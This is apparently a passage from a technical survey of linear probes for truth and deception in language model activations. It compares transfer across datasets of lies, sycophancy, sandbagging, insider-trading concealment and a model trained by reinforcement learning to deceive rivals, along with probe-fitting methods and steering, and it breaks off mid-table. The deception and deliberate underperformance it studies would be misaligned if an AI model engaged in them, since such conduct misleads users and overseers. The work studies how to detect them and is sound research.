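The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the reply, at layer 33 of 80. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four and transferred to some existing tests of strategic deception, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern.

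The good transfer among the five types is somewhat less impressive for two reasons. Ying and colleagues chose the layer, the type of classifier and the averaging over tokens by how well probes transferred within FLEED, so they selected for that success. Also, false claims were often made by adding "not" to true ones, so a probe that links "not" with falsehood would transfer to some extent across the four written types. Because the ethical items have a different format, this cue poorly explains transfer to and from them.

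The failure on sycophancy is harder to attribute to labels. One version of the dataset includes only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so a reply is labeled a lie exactly when its answer is wrong. The results on this version were effectively the same. A probe trained on sycophancy data is nearly perfect on this dataset, so the information is present, and either explanation for failed transfer could still hold.

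Ying and colleagues object to inferring from failed transfer that a shared truth direction is missing. Their objection also applies to low cosines, since a low cosine shows only that training gave two probes different directions. Their own results fit this, as the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The probe trained on definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical ones, while the sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional ones, yet the cosines for these two pairs hardly differed.

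### Scores below chance

The AUROC of 0.28, like the inverted accuracies on negated statements, is more informative than a score near chance, because reversing the probe's scores would give 0.72. The expectation-inverted probe was trained on labels opposite to the facts, and it tends to rank true ordinary statements below false ones, as one would expect if it partly tracks factual truth. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly in both settings would have an AUROC of 0.

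The 0.55 in the other direction is more ambiguous. In FLEED, the true statements are also the ones the user asked for, so a probe trained there could detect either factual truth or compliance with the user's expectation. On the inverted dataset, it should score near 0 if it detects truth and near 1 if it detects compliance. A probe that detects a mixture of the two, or neither, would score near the middle.

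Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity in a game where the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels for either target. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to 1. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

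In a Gemma-2-9B model that reinforcement learning had taught to deceive rivals every time, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. The second probe had twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, and since the prompt states the bit, it may simply read a stored copy of the input.

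Jayabahu also found that one cell of a transfer table can depend heavily on the source sample used to train the probe. He tested 14 system prompt variants on Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he retrained the ally probe for each variant, and from 0.875 to 1.000 when he used one probe trained on a reference prompt for all 14. On one variant, the retrained and reference probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. A working direction therefore existed for that variant, but training on the most closely matched source data did not find it, which is probe overfitting in the broad sense.

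### A cosine weighted by the target data

The plain cosine counts all coordinates equally, including those that barely vary. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied vary mostly along a small number of directions. A probe's weights along the rest hardly change its scores, but they do change its angle to other probes. They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance of the target data. For two probe directions u and w, and the covariance matrix T of all the target items, true and false together, it is

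cos_T(u, w) = uᵀTw / (√(uᵀTu) · √(wᵀTw)).

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the target data, because uᵀTw is the covariance of those scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. When T is the identity matrix, it equals the plain cosine.

Suppose two activations are uncorrelated, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 0.0001. The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) are nearly opposite, with a plain cosine of −0.98. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = +0.98, because the scores depend almost entirely on the first activation, which both directions weight equally.

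Ying and colleagues found that the AUROC of source-trained probes was nearly linear in their Mahalanobis cosine to the target-trained probe, with R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. They attribute the weak correlation that Azizian and colleagues found to the measure rather than the probes. Correlations between activations account for much of the Mahalanobis cosine's improvement over the plain cosine. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte ignored these correlations and weighted each activation only by its own variance, R² on the same truth datasets fell to 0.44. Support overlaps, which compare probes neuron by neuron, also ignore these correlations.

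### Why the weighted cosine restates transfer

An R² of 0.98 suggests that geometry explains transfer. Most of the relationship, however, follows from algebra. Keep the Gaussian model, with m and Σ now taken from the target. Define the separation of a direction w on the target as

s(w) = w·m / √(wᵀΣw).

The separation s(w) is the distance from the midpoint between the two classes' average scores to either average, in units of the scores' standard deviation within a class. The formula from the previous section then becomes AUROC = Φ(√2 · s(w)).

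The direction with the greatest separation is w* = Σ⁻¹m, known as Fisher's discriminant. Logistic regression finds the same direction with unlimited data under this model, so w* stands in for a good target-trained probe. Its separation is

s(w*) = mᵀΣ⁻¹m / √(mᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹m) = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m).

Now take the weighted cosine between any transferred probe w and this best probe, using the covariance Σ within each class. In the numerator, wᵀΣw* = wᵀΣΣ⁻¹m = w·m. In the denominator, √(w*ᵀΣw*) = √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) = s(w*). Therefore

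cos_Σ(w, w*) = w·m / (√(wᵀΣw) · s(w*)) = s(w) / s(w*).

The similarity between a transferred probe and the target's optimal probe is the transferred probe's separation on the target divided by the best possible separation there. Low similarity therefore means that the transferred probe separates the target much worse than the optimal probe does, and the angle doesn't explain why.

Ying and colleagues used the total covariance T instead of Σ. With equal numbers of true and false items, T = Σ + mmᵀ, and the same substitution gives

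cos_T(w, w*) = (s/s*) · √((1 + s*²) / (1 + s²)),

where s and s* are the two separations. If the target is very easy to separate, s* is large and the expression approaches s/√(1 + s²). That is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true/false labels, as it should be, because a near-perfect target probe gives scores that are almost a copy of the labels. The similarity and the AUROC are then two functions of the single number s. They curve in nearly the same way, which produces the straight line:

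| Separation s | AUROC, Φ(√2 s) | Mahalanobis cosine, s/√(1 + s²) | Line 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte prove the closed form and derive the slope, 1/√π (about 0.564). The relationship also holds for probes unrelated to truth, with R² = 0.98 for probes that classify text by the author's or subject's gender and 0.94 for a set of general language benchmarks. The earlier simulations with invented data gave at least 0.95. As expected from the algebra, the fit weakened to 0.79 when they replaced the target's logistic regression probe with one further from the optimum.

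Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested the weighted cosine on a transfer table for deception, built mainly from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine fitted the table with R² = 0.82, against 0.19 for the plain cosine. The correlation between a probe's scores and the labels fitted it better, with R² = 0.93. They note that the weighted cosine reduces to the detector's effect size when the target probe is nearly perfect, which is the limit in the table above.

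The weighted cosine is still useful because it shows that many probes with near-zero plain cosines give similar scores on the data, which weakens the argument from orthogonality. But to compute it, a researcher needs a probe trained on the target dataset, and so needs labelled target items, which could be used to measure transfer directly.

The similarity weighted by Σ also cannot distinguish between the two explanations for failed transfer. The two earlier pairs of invented datasets differ from each other only by a 45-degree rotation, and only one pair has a common truth coordinate. Both pairs have a similarity of 0 and a transfer AUROC of 0.5.

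### Other transfer tables

Averages in transfer tables for related tasks range from below chance to almost perfect. Deception probes in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters are at the low end. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets (role-played lies, concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance) and tested on all three. Mean AUROC on the same dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91 for each model, but the mean over all 30 cross-dataset tests was 0.468. In every model, the probe trained on role-play tended to rank sandbagged answers below honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The role-play items are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging items are multiple-choice answers, so format may account for part of this. In addition, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the replies, and the smaller models only processed them. It is uncertain whether a small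 model represents another model's reply as a lie. However, something in the activations did separate the classes, because probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 or more.

The type of detector also matters. *TriLens* (2026) compares three hallucination detectors on the same four benchmarks, training on one and testing on the others. The TriLens detector uses the uncertainty of the next-word prediction that each layer's activations would give. It averaged 0.848 on benchmarks it wasn't trained on and 0.907 on the one it was. ICR Probe, which tracks changes across layers, averaged 0.738 and 0.825, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 0.678 and 0.778. Since all three were tested on the same benchmarks, a signal missing from the target benchmark cannot be the whole reason the weaker detectors' scores dropped. But TriLens does not use a direction in activation space, so its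 success doesn't establish that a shared truth direction exists.

At the other extreme, Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports almost lossless transfer from TruthfulQA to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. AUROCs on MMLU were between 0.993 and 1.000 for four models and 0.91 for the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. Unlike ordinary truth probes, these were trained to distinguish the activations of two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A probe could do this by detecting differences between the versions that have nothing to do with truth. In a control experiment, probes distinguished two versions fine-tuned on unrelated data, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on.

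The direction that separated the control versions had an average cosine below 0.05 with the "honesty" direction in every model, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two are distinct. This evidence is weak, because the plain cosine is a poor predictor of whether two probes behave alike. On paraphrased versions of the TruthfulQA questions, the honesty direction's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. A probe that transfers to a new benchmark but fails when its own questions are reworded probably does not detect truth.

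The wording of statements can also cause transfer to fail. Garg computed a "transfer floor" for Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training a classifier on the words of the source statements, without a model's activations, and testing it on the target. The floor from "x is larger than y" to "x is smaller than y" is an accuracy of 0.00. Statements that begin with a large number tend to be true in the first dataset and false in the second, so a classifier that learns only which numbers come first gets every answer wrong. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe had an accuracy of 0.07 on this pair in LLaMA-2-13B, about what the wording alone would produce. In LLaMA-2-70B its accuracy was 0.55, which is close to chance and would count as a failure in most transfer tables, but is far above what a probe following the wording would score.

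## Difference of means against logistic regression

Most transfer tables contain one kind of probe, so a low score could come from the model's activations or from how the researcher fitted the probe. Fitting a second kind of probe helps to tell these apart. If two probes are trained on the same activations and labels and one transfers much better, the difference comes from how the probes were fitted. The better score also shows that the source data were enough to find a direction that ranks the target's items. This is stronger evidence of a shared direction than the success of a probe trained on both datasets, which could have added in a direction that works only on the target. If both probes fail, we can conclude much less, since both may have the same flaw.

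Truth probes are usually trained with difference of means or logistic regression, and researchers disagree about which to use. Marks and Tegmark recommended difference of means in 2023. Ying and colleagues, who tuned their probes for transfer, chose logistic regression in 2026.

### Two directions from the same data

Write μ⁺ for the average activation vector of the true statements and μ⁻ for that of the false ones. The difference-of-means direction is

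w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The subtraction removes any property that is equally common among true and false statements. Paired data is attractive because the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In the paired city statements, the city therefore contributes nothing to w, but the association between city and country differs within each pair and still contributes.

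Logistic regression adds a correction for variation inside each class. Take the Gaussian model again, with class means m and −m and covariance Σ. With equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule makes the log odds that a statement with activations x is true the difference between two log densities:

−½(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) + ½(x + m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + m) = 2mᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The terms quadratic in x cancel, which leaves a linear function. Logistic regression fits a linear function to the log odds, so with unlimited data it recovers the weights 2Σ⁻¹m, which equal Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Marks and Tegmark prove this theorem by first rescaling the activations so that every direction has variance 1. Linear discriminant analysis, the usual way to compute Fisher's discriminant, estimates the means and the covariance separately and then combines them in the same formula.

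Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ lowers the weight on directions in which statements of the same class vary a lot and raises it on directions in which they vary little. Marks and Tegmark use this version of their probe only for held-out statements from the source dataset. They drop Σ⁻¹ on other datasets because it reflects the source's nuisance features, which may differ elsewhere.

These formulas assume plenty of data. With fewer statements than activation dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and many directions separate the true training statements from the false ones perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent turns the logistic regression direction towards the maximum-margin direction. The boundary for that direction lies as far as possible from the nearest training statements on either side, so it depends only on those statements.

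In a variant of the earlier sentence-length example, truth again moves the activations by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), and length adds t · (0.6, 0.8), with t between −2 and 2. The maximum-margin direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the effect of length and 37 degrees from (1, 0). Every true statement scores 0.8 along this direction and every false one scores −0.8, whereas the classes overlap along (1, 0).

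### When the tilt helps and when it hurts

A Gaussian version of this example shows what the tilt does to transfer. Let m = (1, 0) and let the source covariance be

Σ = 0.1 I + 4uuᵀ, with u = (0.6, 0.8).

Every direction has variance 0.1, and a nuisance feature adds variance 4 along u, so Σ = [[1.54, 1.92], [1.92, 2.66]]. The direction Σ⁻¹m is (6.49, −4.68), which is almost at right angles to u. Its separation on the source is √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) = 2.55, so its AUROC is Φ(√2 × 2.55), about 0.9998. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 0). Its scores have variance 1.54, so its separation is 1/√1.54 = 0.81 and its AUROC is 0.87.

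In the target, truth still moves the activations along (1, 0), but the nuisance varies along v = (−0.6, 0.8). The logistic regression direction, which cancelled the variation along u, now picks up most of the variation along v. Its separation falls to 0.42 and its AUROC to 0.72. The difference-of-means probe still has an AUROC of 0.87 because the variance along (1, 0) has not changed.

Marks and Tegmark use an example of this kind to argue for difference of means, but small changes to it reverse the ranking:

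| Target compared with source | Difference of means, source → target | Logistic regression, source → target |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance still varies along u | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.9998 → 0.9998 |
| Nuisance varies along v instead | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.9998 → 0.72 |
| Nuisance varies along u in both, but accompanies truth in the source and falsehood in the target | 0.92 → 0.50 | 0.9999 → 0.9996 |
| Nuisance varies little within a class and reverses as in the earlier example with means (1, 2) and (1, −2) | 0.999 → 0.03 | 0.999 → 0.03 |

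In the third row, the class means are ±((1, 0) + u) in the source and ±((1, 0) − u) in the target. Difference of means picks up the nuisance because it uses only the averages. Logistic regression gives the nuisance almost no weight because statements within each class vary so much along u that u is a poor guide to truth. In the fourth row, both methods learn the nuisance and fail, so neither is reliable when a nuisance feature closely tracks the label.

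In the second row, difference of means beats logistic regression but scores only 0.87, while a target-trained probe would score 0.9998. A transfer score can therefore be well below the target-trained score even if the truth feature has not moved.

### The penalty connects the two probes

In practice, researchers add a penalty on large weights, and its strength decides how far logistic regression tilts. With centred activations xᵢ and labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the probe minimises

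Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)|w|².

Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (1/λ) Σᵢ yᵢ σ(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The factor σ(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for statement i. When λ is small, the weights grow, this factor falls to almost zero for easy statements, and the borderline ones determine the direction. When λ is large, w stays close to zero and the factor is about ½ for every statement. With n statements split equally between true and false, the sum then reduces to

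w ≈ (n/4λ)(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

which is the difference-of-means direction. The two probes are thus two ends of one scale. If the researcher first divides each activation by its standard deviation, a strong penalty leads to a slightly different end point, in which each activation's difference in means is divided by its variance.

A squared penalty on a least-squares probe amounts to adding a constant k to the variance of every direction, which gives w = (Σ + kI)⁻¹m. This is a reasonable stand-in for penalised logistic regression in the example where the nuisance moves from u to v:

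| k | AUROC on source | AUROC on target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (logistic regression) | 0.9998 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Very large (difference of means) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A researcher who chooses the penalty by its score on held-out source statements would pick the first row, which transfers worst.

Published probes use very different penalty settings. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* uses λ = 10 on activations rescaled to unit variance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses C = 1, the default in the scikit-learn library, and Ying and colleagues use C = 0.0001. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations and, when the loss is a sum as above, on the number of statements.

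Accuracy may be a poor measure of how much the penalty has changed a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regression probes to activations from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while prompts told the model to answer deceptively. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 at C = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and with no penalty. They then compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each penalised probe to the top 30 in the unpenalised probe. The lists shared 23 features at C = 1 (Jaccard overlap 0.62), 18 at C = 0.1 (0.43) and 4 at C = 0.01 (0.07). Tiwari and colleagues concluded that "the features the probe relies on" has no definite meaning until the penalty is fixed, and they used TTPD, a probe that accounts for whether a statement is affirmative or negated and has no penalty to set.

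The same sensitivity can affect claims about the model. Ying and colleagues found that probes for sycophantic lying agreed less with probes for other kinds of truth in chat models than in their base models. In two Qwen models, this difference appeared only with a penalty of 1, not with the 0.0001 used in the main experiments. Both analyses used the same activations, so drawing a conclusion about Qwen from these results requires a reason to prefer one penalty.

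### Transfer and steering in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared the probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained on city statements, on number comparisons ("x is larger than y"), on each of these together with its opposites, and on a control dataset of nonfactual text. They averaged each probe's accuracy over the datasets it was not trained on. They always centred the data, which makes a misplaced threshold less likely to cause a failure.

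At 13 and 70 billion parameters, difference of means transferred about as well as logistic regression and CCS, a method that finds a truth direction from pairs of contradictory statements without labels. With all three methods, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. At 7 billion parameters, difference of means did worse than the other two. A possible reason, which Marks and Tegmark do not offer, is that this model's activations grouped number statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". If such variation is strong and similar across datasets, logistic regression can cancel it but difference of means cannot, as in the first row of the table of four cases.

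Transfer accuracy gave little reason to prefer difference of means on the larger models, so the argument for it rests on a steering experiment. The researchers gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". They recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE as the next word. They then repeated the test with a vector along the probe's direction added to the activations at the end of false statements, to make the model treat them as true, or subtracted at the end of true statements, to make the model treat them as false.

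They summarise the result as a normalised indirect effect. Let PD⁺ and PD⁻ be the average probability differences for true and false statements without intervention, and let PD⁻* be the average for false statements with the vector added. The effect is

(PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

An effect of 0 means the vector changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. If true statements average +0.8 and false ones −0.6, a vector that lifts the false ones to +0.5 has an effect of 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. The effect in the other direction is calculated the same way. Each pair in the table lists the false-to-true effect first and the true-to-false effect second.

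| Training data | 13B, difference of means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.54, 1.02 |
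| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.46 |

On the 13-billion-parameter model, difference of means steers far better than logistic regression, although the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the steering gap is much smaller, and logistic regression is ahead in two of the eight comparisons that use true and false statements.

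Part of this gap follows from how the experiment scales the vectors. Marks and Tegmark choose the length so that, by the probe's own score, adding the vector turns the average false statement into the average true one. Write δ for μ⁺ − μ⁻. For the difference-of-means probe, the scaled vector is δ itself. For a logistic regression probe with weights w, it is

(w·δ / |w|²) w,

which is the projection of δ onto w. Its length is |δ| times the cosine of the angle between them, so logistic regression always gives the smaller push unless the two directions coincide.

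In the tilt example, δ is (2, 0) and the logistic regression vector is (1.31, −0.95). Adding the logistic regression vector to an activation produces 66% of the shift that separates true from false statements. It also moves the second coordinate, which carries no information about truth in this example. A probe can detect truth almost perfectly and still steer weakly, because the best weights for detecting a feature partly serve to cancel other features. Weak steering is therefore poor evidence that logistic regression learned something other than truth.

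The control dataset raises a doubt about difference of means too. Its texts end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, according to LLaMA-13B, and its labels don't depend on truth. Probes trained on it classify truth badly, and do worse than chance on some datasets. Yet on the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means vector from this dataset had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, higher than any logistic regression probe trained on true and false statements.

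Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements. A vector that makes a statement seem likely would also make the model call it true. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference-of-means effect comes from truth and how much from probability. Steering on the negated Spanish statements would be more informative, since the correlation there is −0.89 and the two explanations predict opposite effects.

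### Later comparisons of transfer

Liu and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA failed on other datasets with either method, and that difference of means did slightly worse than logistic regression. They also trained both kinds of probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds. A second version added other datasets of the same kind as the test dataset to the training data, and a third also added training items from the test dataset itself. The figures are percentage accuracies.

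| Training data | Test data | Model | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | LLaMA2-7b-chat | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | LLaMA2-7b-chat | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets | Unseen kinds of task | LLaMA2-7b-chat | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Plus related datasets | Unseen datasets | LLaMA2-7b-chat | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| Plus the test datasets | Held-out items | LLaMA2-7b-chat | 79.1 | 71.6 |
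| 41 datasets | Unseen kinds of task | LLaMA2-13b-chat | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| 41 datasets | Unseen kinds of task | Mistral-7b | 72.2 | 77.1 |

Difference of means was slightly ahead of logistic regression on unseen kinds of task in the LLaMA models and five points ahead in Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that it overfits less because it involves no optimisation. Differences on individual datasets were larger and went in both directions. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, logistic regression was nine points better on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, while difference of means was twelve points better on XSum, another summarisation dataset. A method that was consistently better at finding a shared truth direction would be unlikely to win on one summarisation dataset and lose on another.

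Adding the test datasets to the training data raised logistic regression by ten points over its score on unseen kinds of task, but raised difference of means by only one. Difference of means averages over many datasets, so the new items barely change its direction, whereas logistic regression can put weight on any direction that separates them. The ten-point gain measures truth information that was readable in the target but that neither probe found without target data, although some of the gain may come from nuisance features of the target.

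A cleaner test changes one property of the data at a time. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand notes, and casual internet writing. Using four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in every style.

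Outside the textbook style, the logistic regression probe's AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 from 0.775, while the difference of means probe's fell by 0.075. The gap between the two losses was largest in Qwen2.5-7B (0.126 for logistic regression against 0.073 for difference of means) and almost absent in Llama-3-8B (0.104 against 0.101). Difference of means did better on clinical notes in every model, by 0.070 on average. Although clinical notes are only one of three styles, this advantage is large enough to account for the whole difference in average loss.

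Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which they think ties logistic regression too closely to textbook language. The formula for w above suggests the opposite, because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards difference of means. They used scikit-learn's default penalty, which may have been too weak for 800 training examples and thousands of activations. Comparing several penalties on clinical notes would settle whether it was too strong or too weak.

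In the same experiment, the effect of the probe type was small compared with the effect of how the researchers picked the layer. The logistic regression probe's average loss was 0.095 when they picked the best layer separately for each style, and 0.080 when they picked the one layer per model that did best across all four styles. It was 0.160 when they picked the layer using only textbook questions, which is the only one of the three methods that works without target data.

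Ying and colleagues had target data, and when they used it to tune their probes for transfer among the five kinds of truth, logistic regression beat difference of means and linear discriminant analysis. The order of their search favoured logistic regression, because they used it to choose the five best layers and only then compared the three methods on those layers. A layer where difference of means did unusually well might therefore have been left out. After choosing logistic regression, they tried six penalties from 0.000001 to 10,000 and settled on 0.0001. Their result shows that lightly penalised logistic regression can transfer well when the researcher can check transfer during tuning, but not that the same settings would be best for an unfamiliar target.

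More elaborate probes have had mixed results. Mishra and colleagues gained only 0.037 AUROC on average from a neural network with one hidden layer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which studies probes that estimate a model's uncertainty, found that more flexible probes helped with some weak inputs but did not consistently improve transfer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a multiclass probe beat difference of means, but transferred less well when trained on city locations than on word definitions, which cover many topics.

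### When the choice of probe matters

The gap between the two probes' scores on held-out source items gives some warning of whether they will transfer differently. If difference of means and logistic regression score almost equally well, the Gaussian model implies that their directions differ appreciably only along dimensions where the source data hardly vary. Their transfer can then differ only if the target data vary a lot along those dimensions. If logistic regression scores clearly better, it is cancelling some nuisance feature, and the choice between the probes depends on whether that feature behaves the same way in the target. The gap may be invisible when both AUROCs are close to 1, as they are on many datasets of simple statements, so separation in standard deviations is a more useful measure here.

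Agreement between probes is harder to interpret. For example, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes were difference of means, logistic regression, a small neural network and a linear support vector machine, which looks for the maximum-margin direction while allowing some errors. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the differences between the probes were negligible.

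Bao and colleagues infer that the probes fail because weaker models do not represent truth consistently across negation, and that simple probes are good enough to find a truth direction where one exists. The trend across models supports some role for the model, since the same four methods gave different results on the same statements. But the agreement among the probes adds little, because all four learned only from affirmative statements and so could all have followed association instead of truth. A larger model may have a stronger truth feature relative to the association feature, which would improve the transfer of every probe even if the smaller model also has a truth feature.

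They also ran the probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROCs on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes could not have created a truth direction out of arbitrary activations. But a random network has learned neither truth nor which words belong together, so this control can't show whether a probe follows truth or word association.

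## Training on several datasets and testing on one left out

Bao and colleagues trained all four of the probes they compared only on affirmative statements, so changing the classifier could not separate truth from word association, but changing the training data might. Training one probe on several datasets makes a nuisance feature less useful to it if that feature accompanies truth in only some of them. People usually do this to build a better detector, but it also tests whether a shared truth direction exists.

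Researchers can train a probe on a mix of datasets and test it either on new items from those datasets or on a dataset left out of the mix. If the probe fails on new items from its own mix, that is strong evidence against a shared direction, because a linear probe with enough data would normally find a direction that works on all the datasets if one existed. Success on those items is weak evidence for a shared direction, since a sum of unrelated directions can also achieve it. Success on a left-out dataset is stronger evidence, but failure there is ambiguous, because the probe may have relied on nuisance features common to all its training datasets.

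### Statements and their opposites

The simplest mix is a dataset and its opposite. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on city statements together with their negations, and on "x is larger than y" together with "x is smaller than y". In both cases, adding the opposite statements raised a probe's average accuracy on the datasets it was not trained on, including company facts and sentences joining two city statements with "and" or "or".

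Their explanation is that nuisance features with opposite signs cancel, as in an equal mix of the invented datasets with means (1, 2) and (1, −2). If a share q of the training statements comes from the second dataset, the difference-of-means direction is (1, 2(1 − 2q)), so the nuisance cancels fully only when q = 1/2. Mixing also raises the variance of the nuisance within each class to 1 + 16q(1 − q), and linear discriminant analysis divides the nuisance weight by that variance.

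| Share of training data from the second dataset | Difference of means, AUROC on the second dataset | Linear discriminant analysis, AUROC on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A difference-of-means probe stays inverted until the second dataset makes up 37.5% of the training mix, and a linear discriminant analysis probe stays inverted until it makes up about 14%. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment, about 3% was enough to remove the inversion, perhaps because their probe was a nonlinear network that could learn a separate rule for sentences containing "not".

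Cancellation helps only if a truth coordinate remains. With means (0, 2) and (0, −2), none remains, and no linear probe can do well on both datasets. LLaMA-2-13B seems to go through a similar stage in its early layers, where the direction separating true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and finally they align. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on affirmative city statements gave inverted predictions on negations in layers 4 to 10 but transferred well in the middle layers.

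The gain from adding negated city statements came mostly from one test dataset, the negated Spanish vocabulary. The probe may have found a shared truth direction because the effect of word association cancelled out, or it may have added a direction specific to sentences with "not", which appear in both the training and the test data. The second explanation does not apply to the gain from adding "smaller than", because neither number dataset contains a negation and both differ in structure from all the others. That gain is therefore better evidence for a shared direction. The feature that cancels there may be the size of the first number, since a larger first number makes a statement more likely to be true in one dataset and more likely to be false in the other.

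### Testing on datasets from the mix

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying. On new items, it did about as well as the best single-dataset probe for each kind, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies that probes trained on ordinary statements had missed. They concluded that general truth directions exist and that the single-dataset probes had failed to find them.

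The expectation-inverted data complicate this conclusion. True statements count as lies in these data, so a probe that detected only factual truth would score near 0 on them. The joint probe does well on both these data and ordinary statements, so it must rely at least partly on something other than factual truth.

Suppose the activations have three coordinates: factual truth, doing what the user asked, and a feature specific to sycophancy. Let half the difference between the mean activations of honest and lying items be (5, 5, 0) for ordinary statements, (−5, 5, 0) for expectation-inverted ones and (0, 0, 5) for sycophantic ones. In an equal mix of the three, the difference of means points along (0, 2, 1).

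| Direction | Ordinary statements | Expectation-inverted | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary statements, (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
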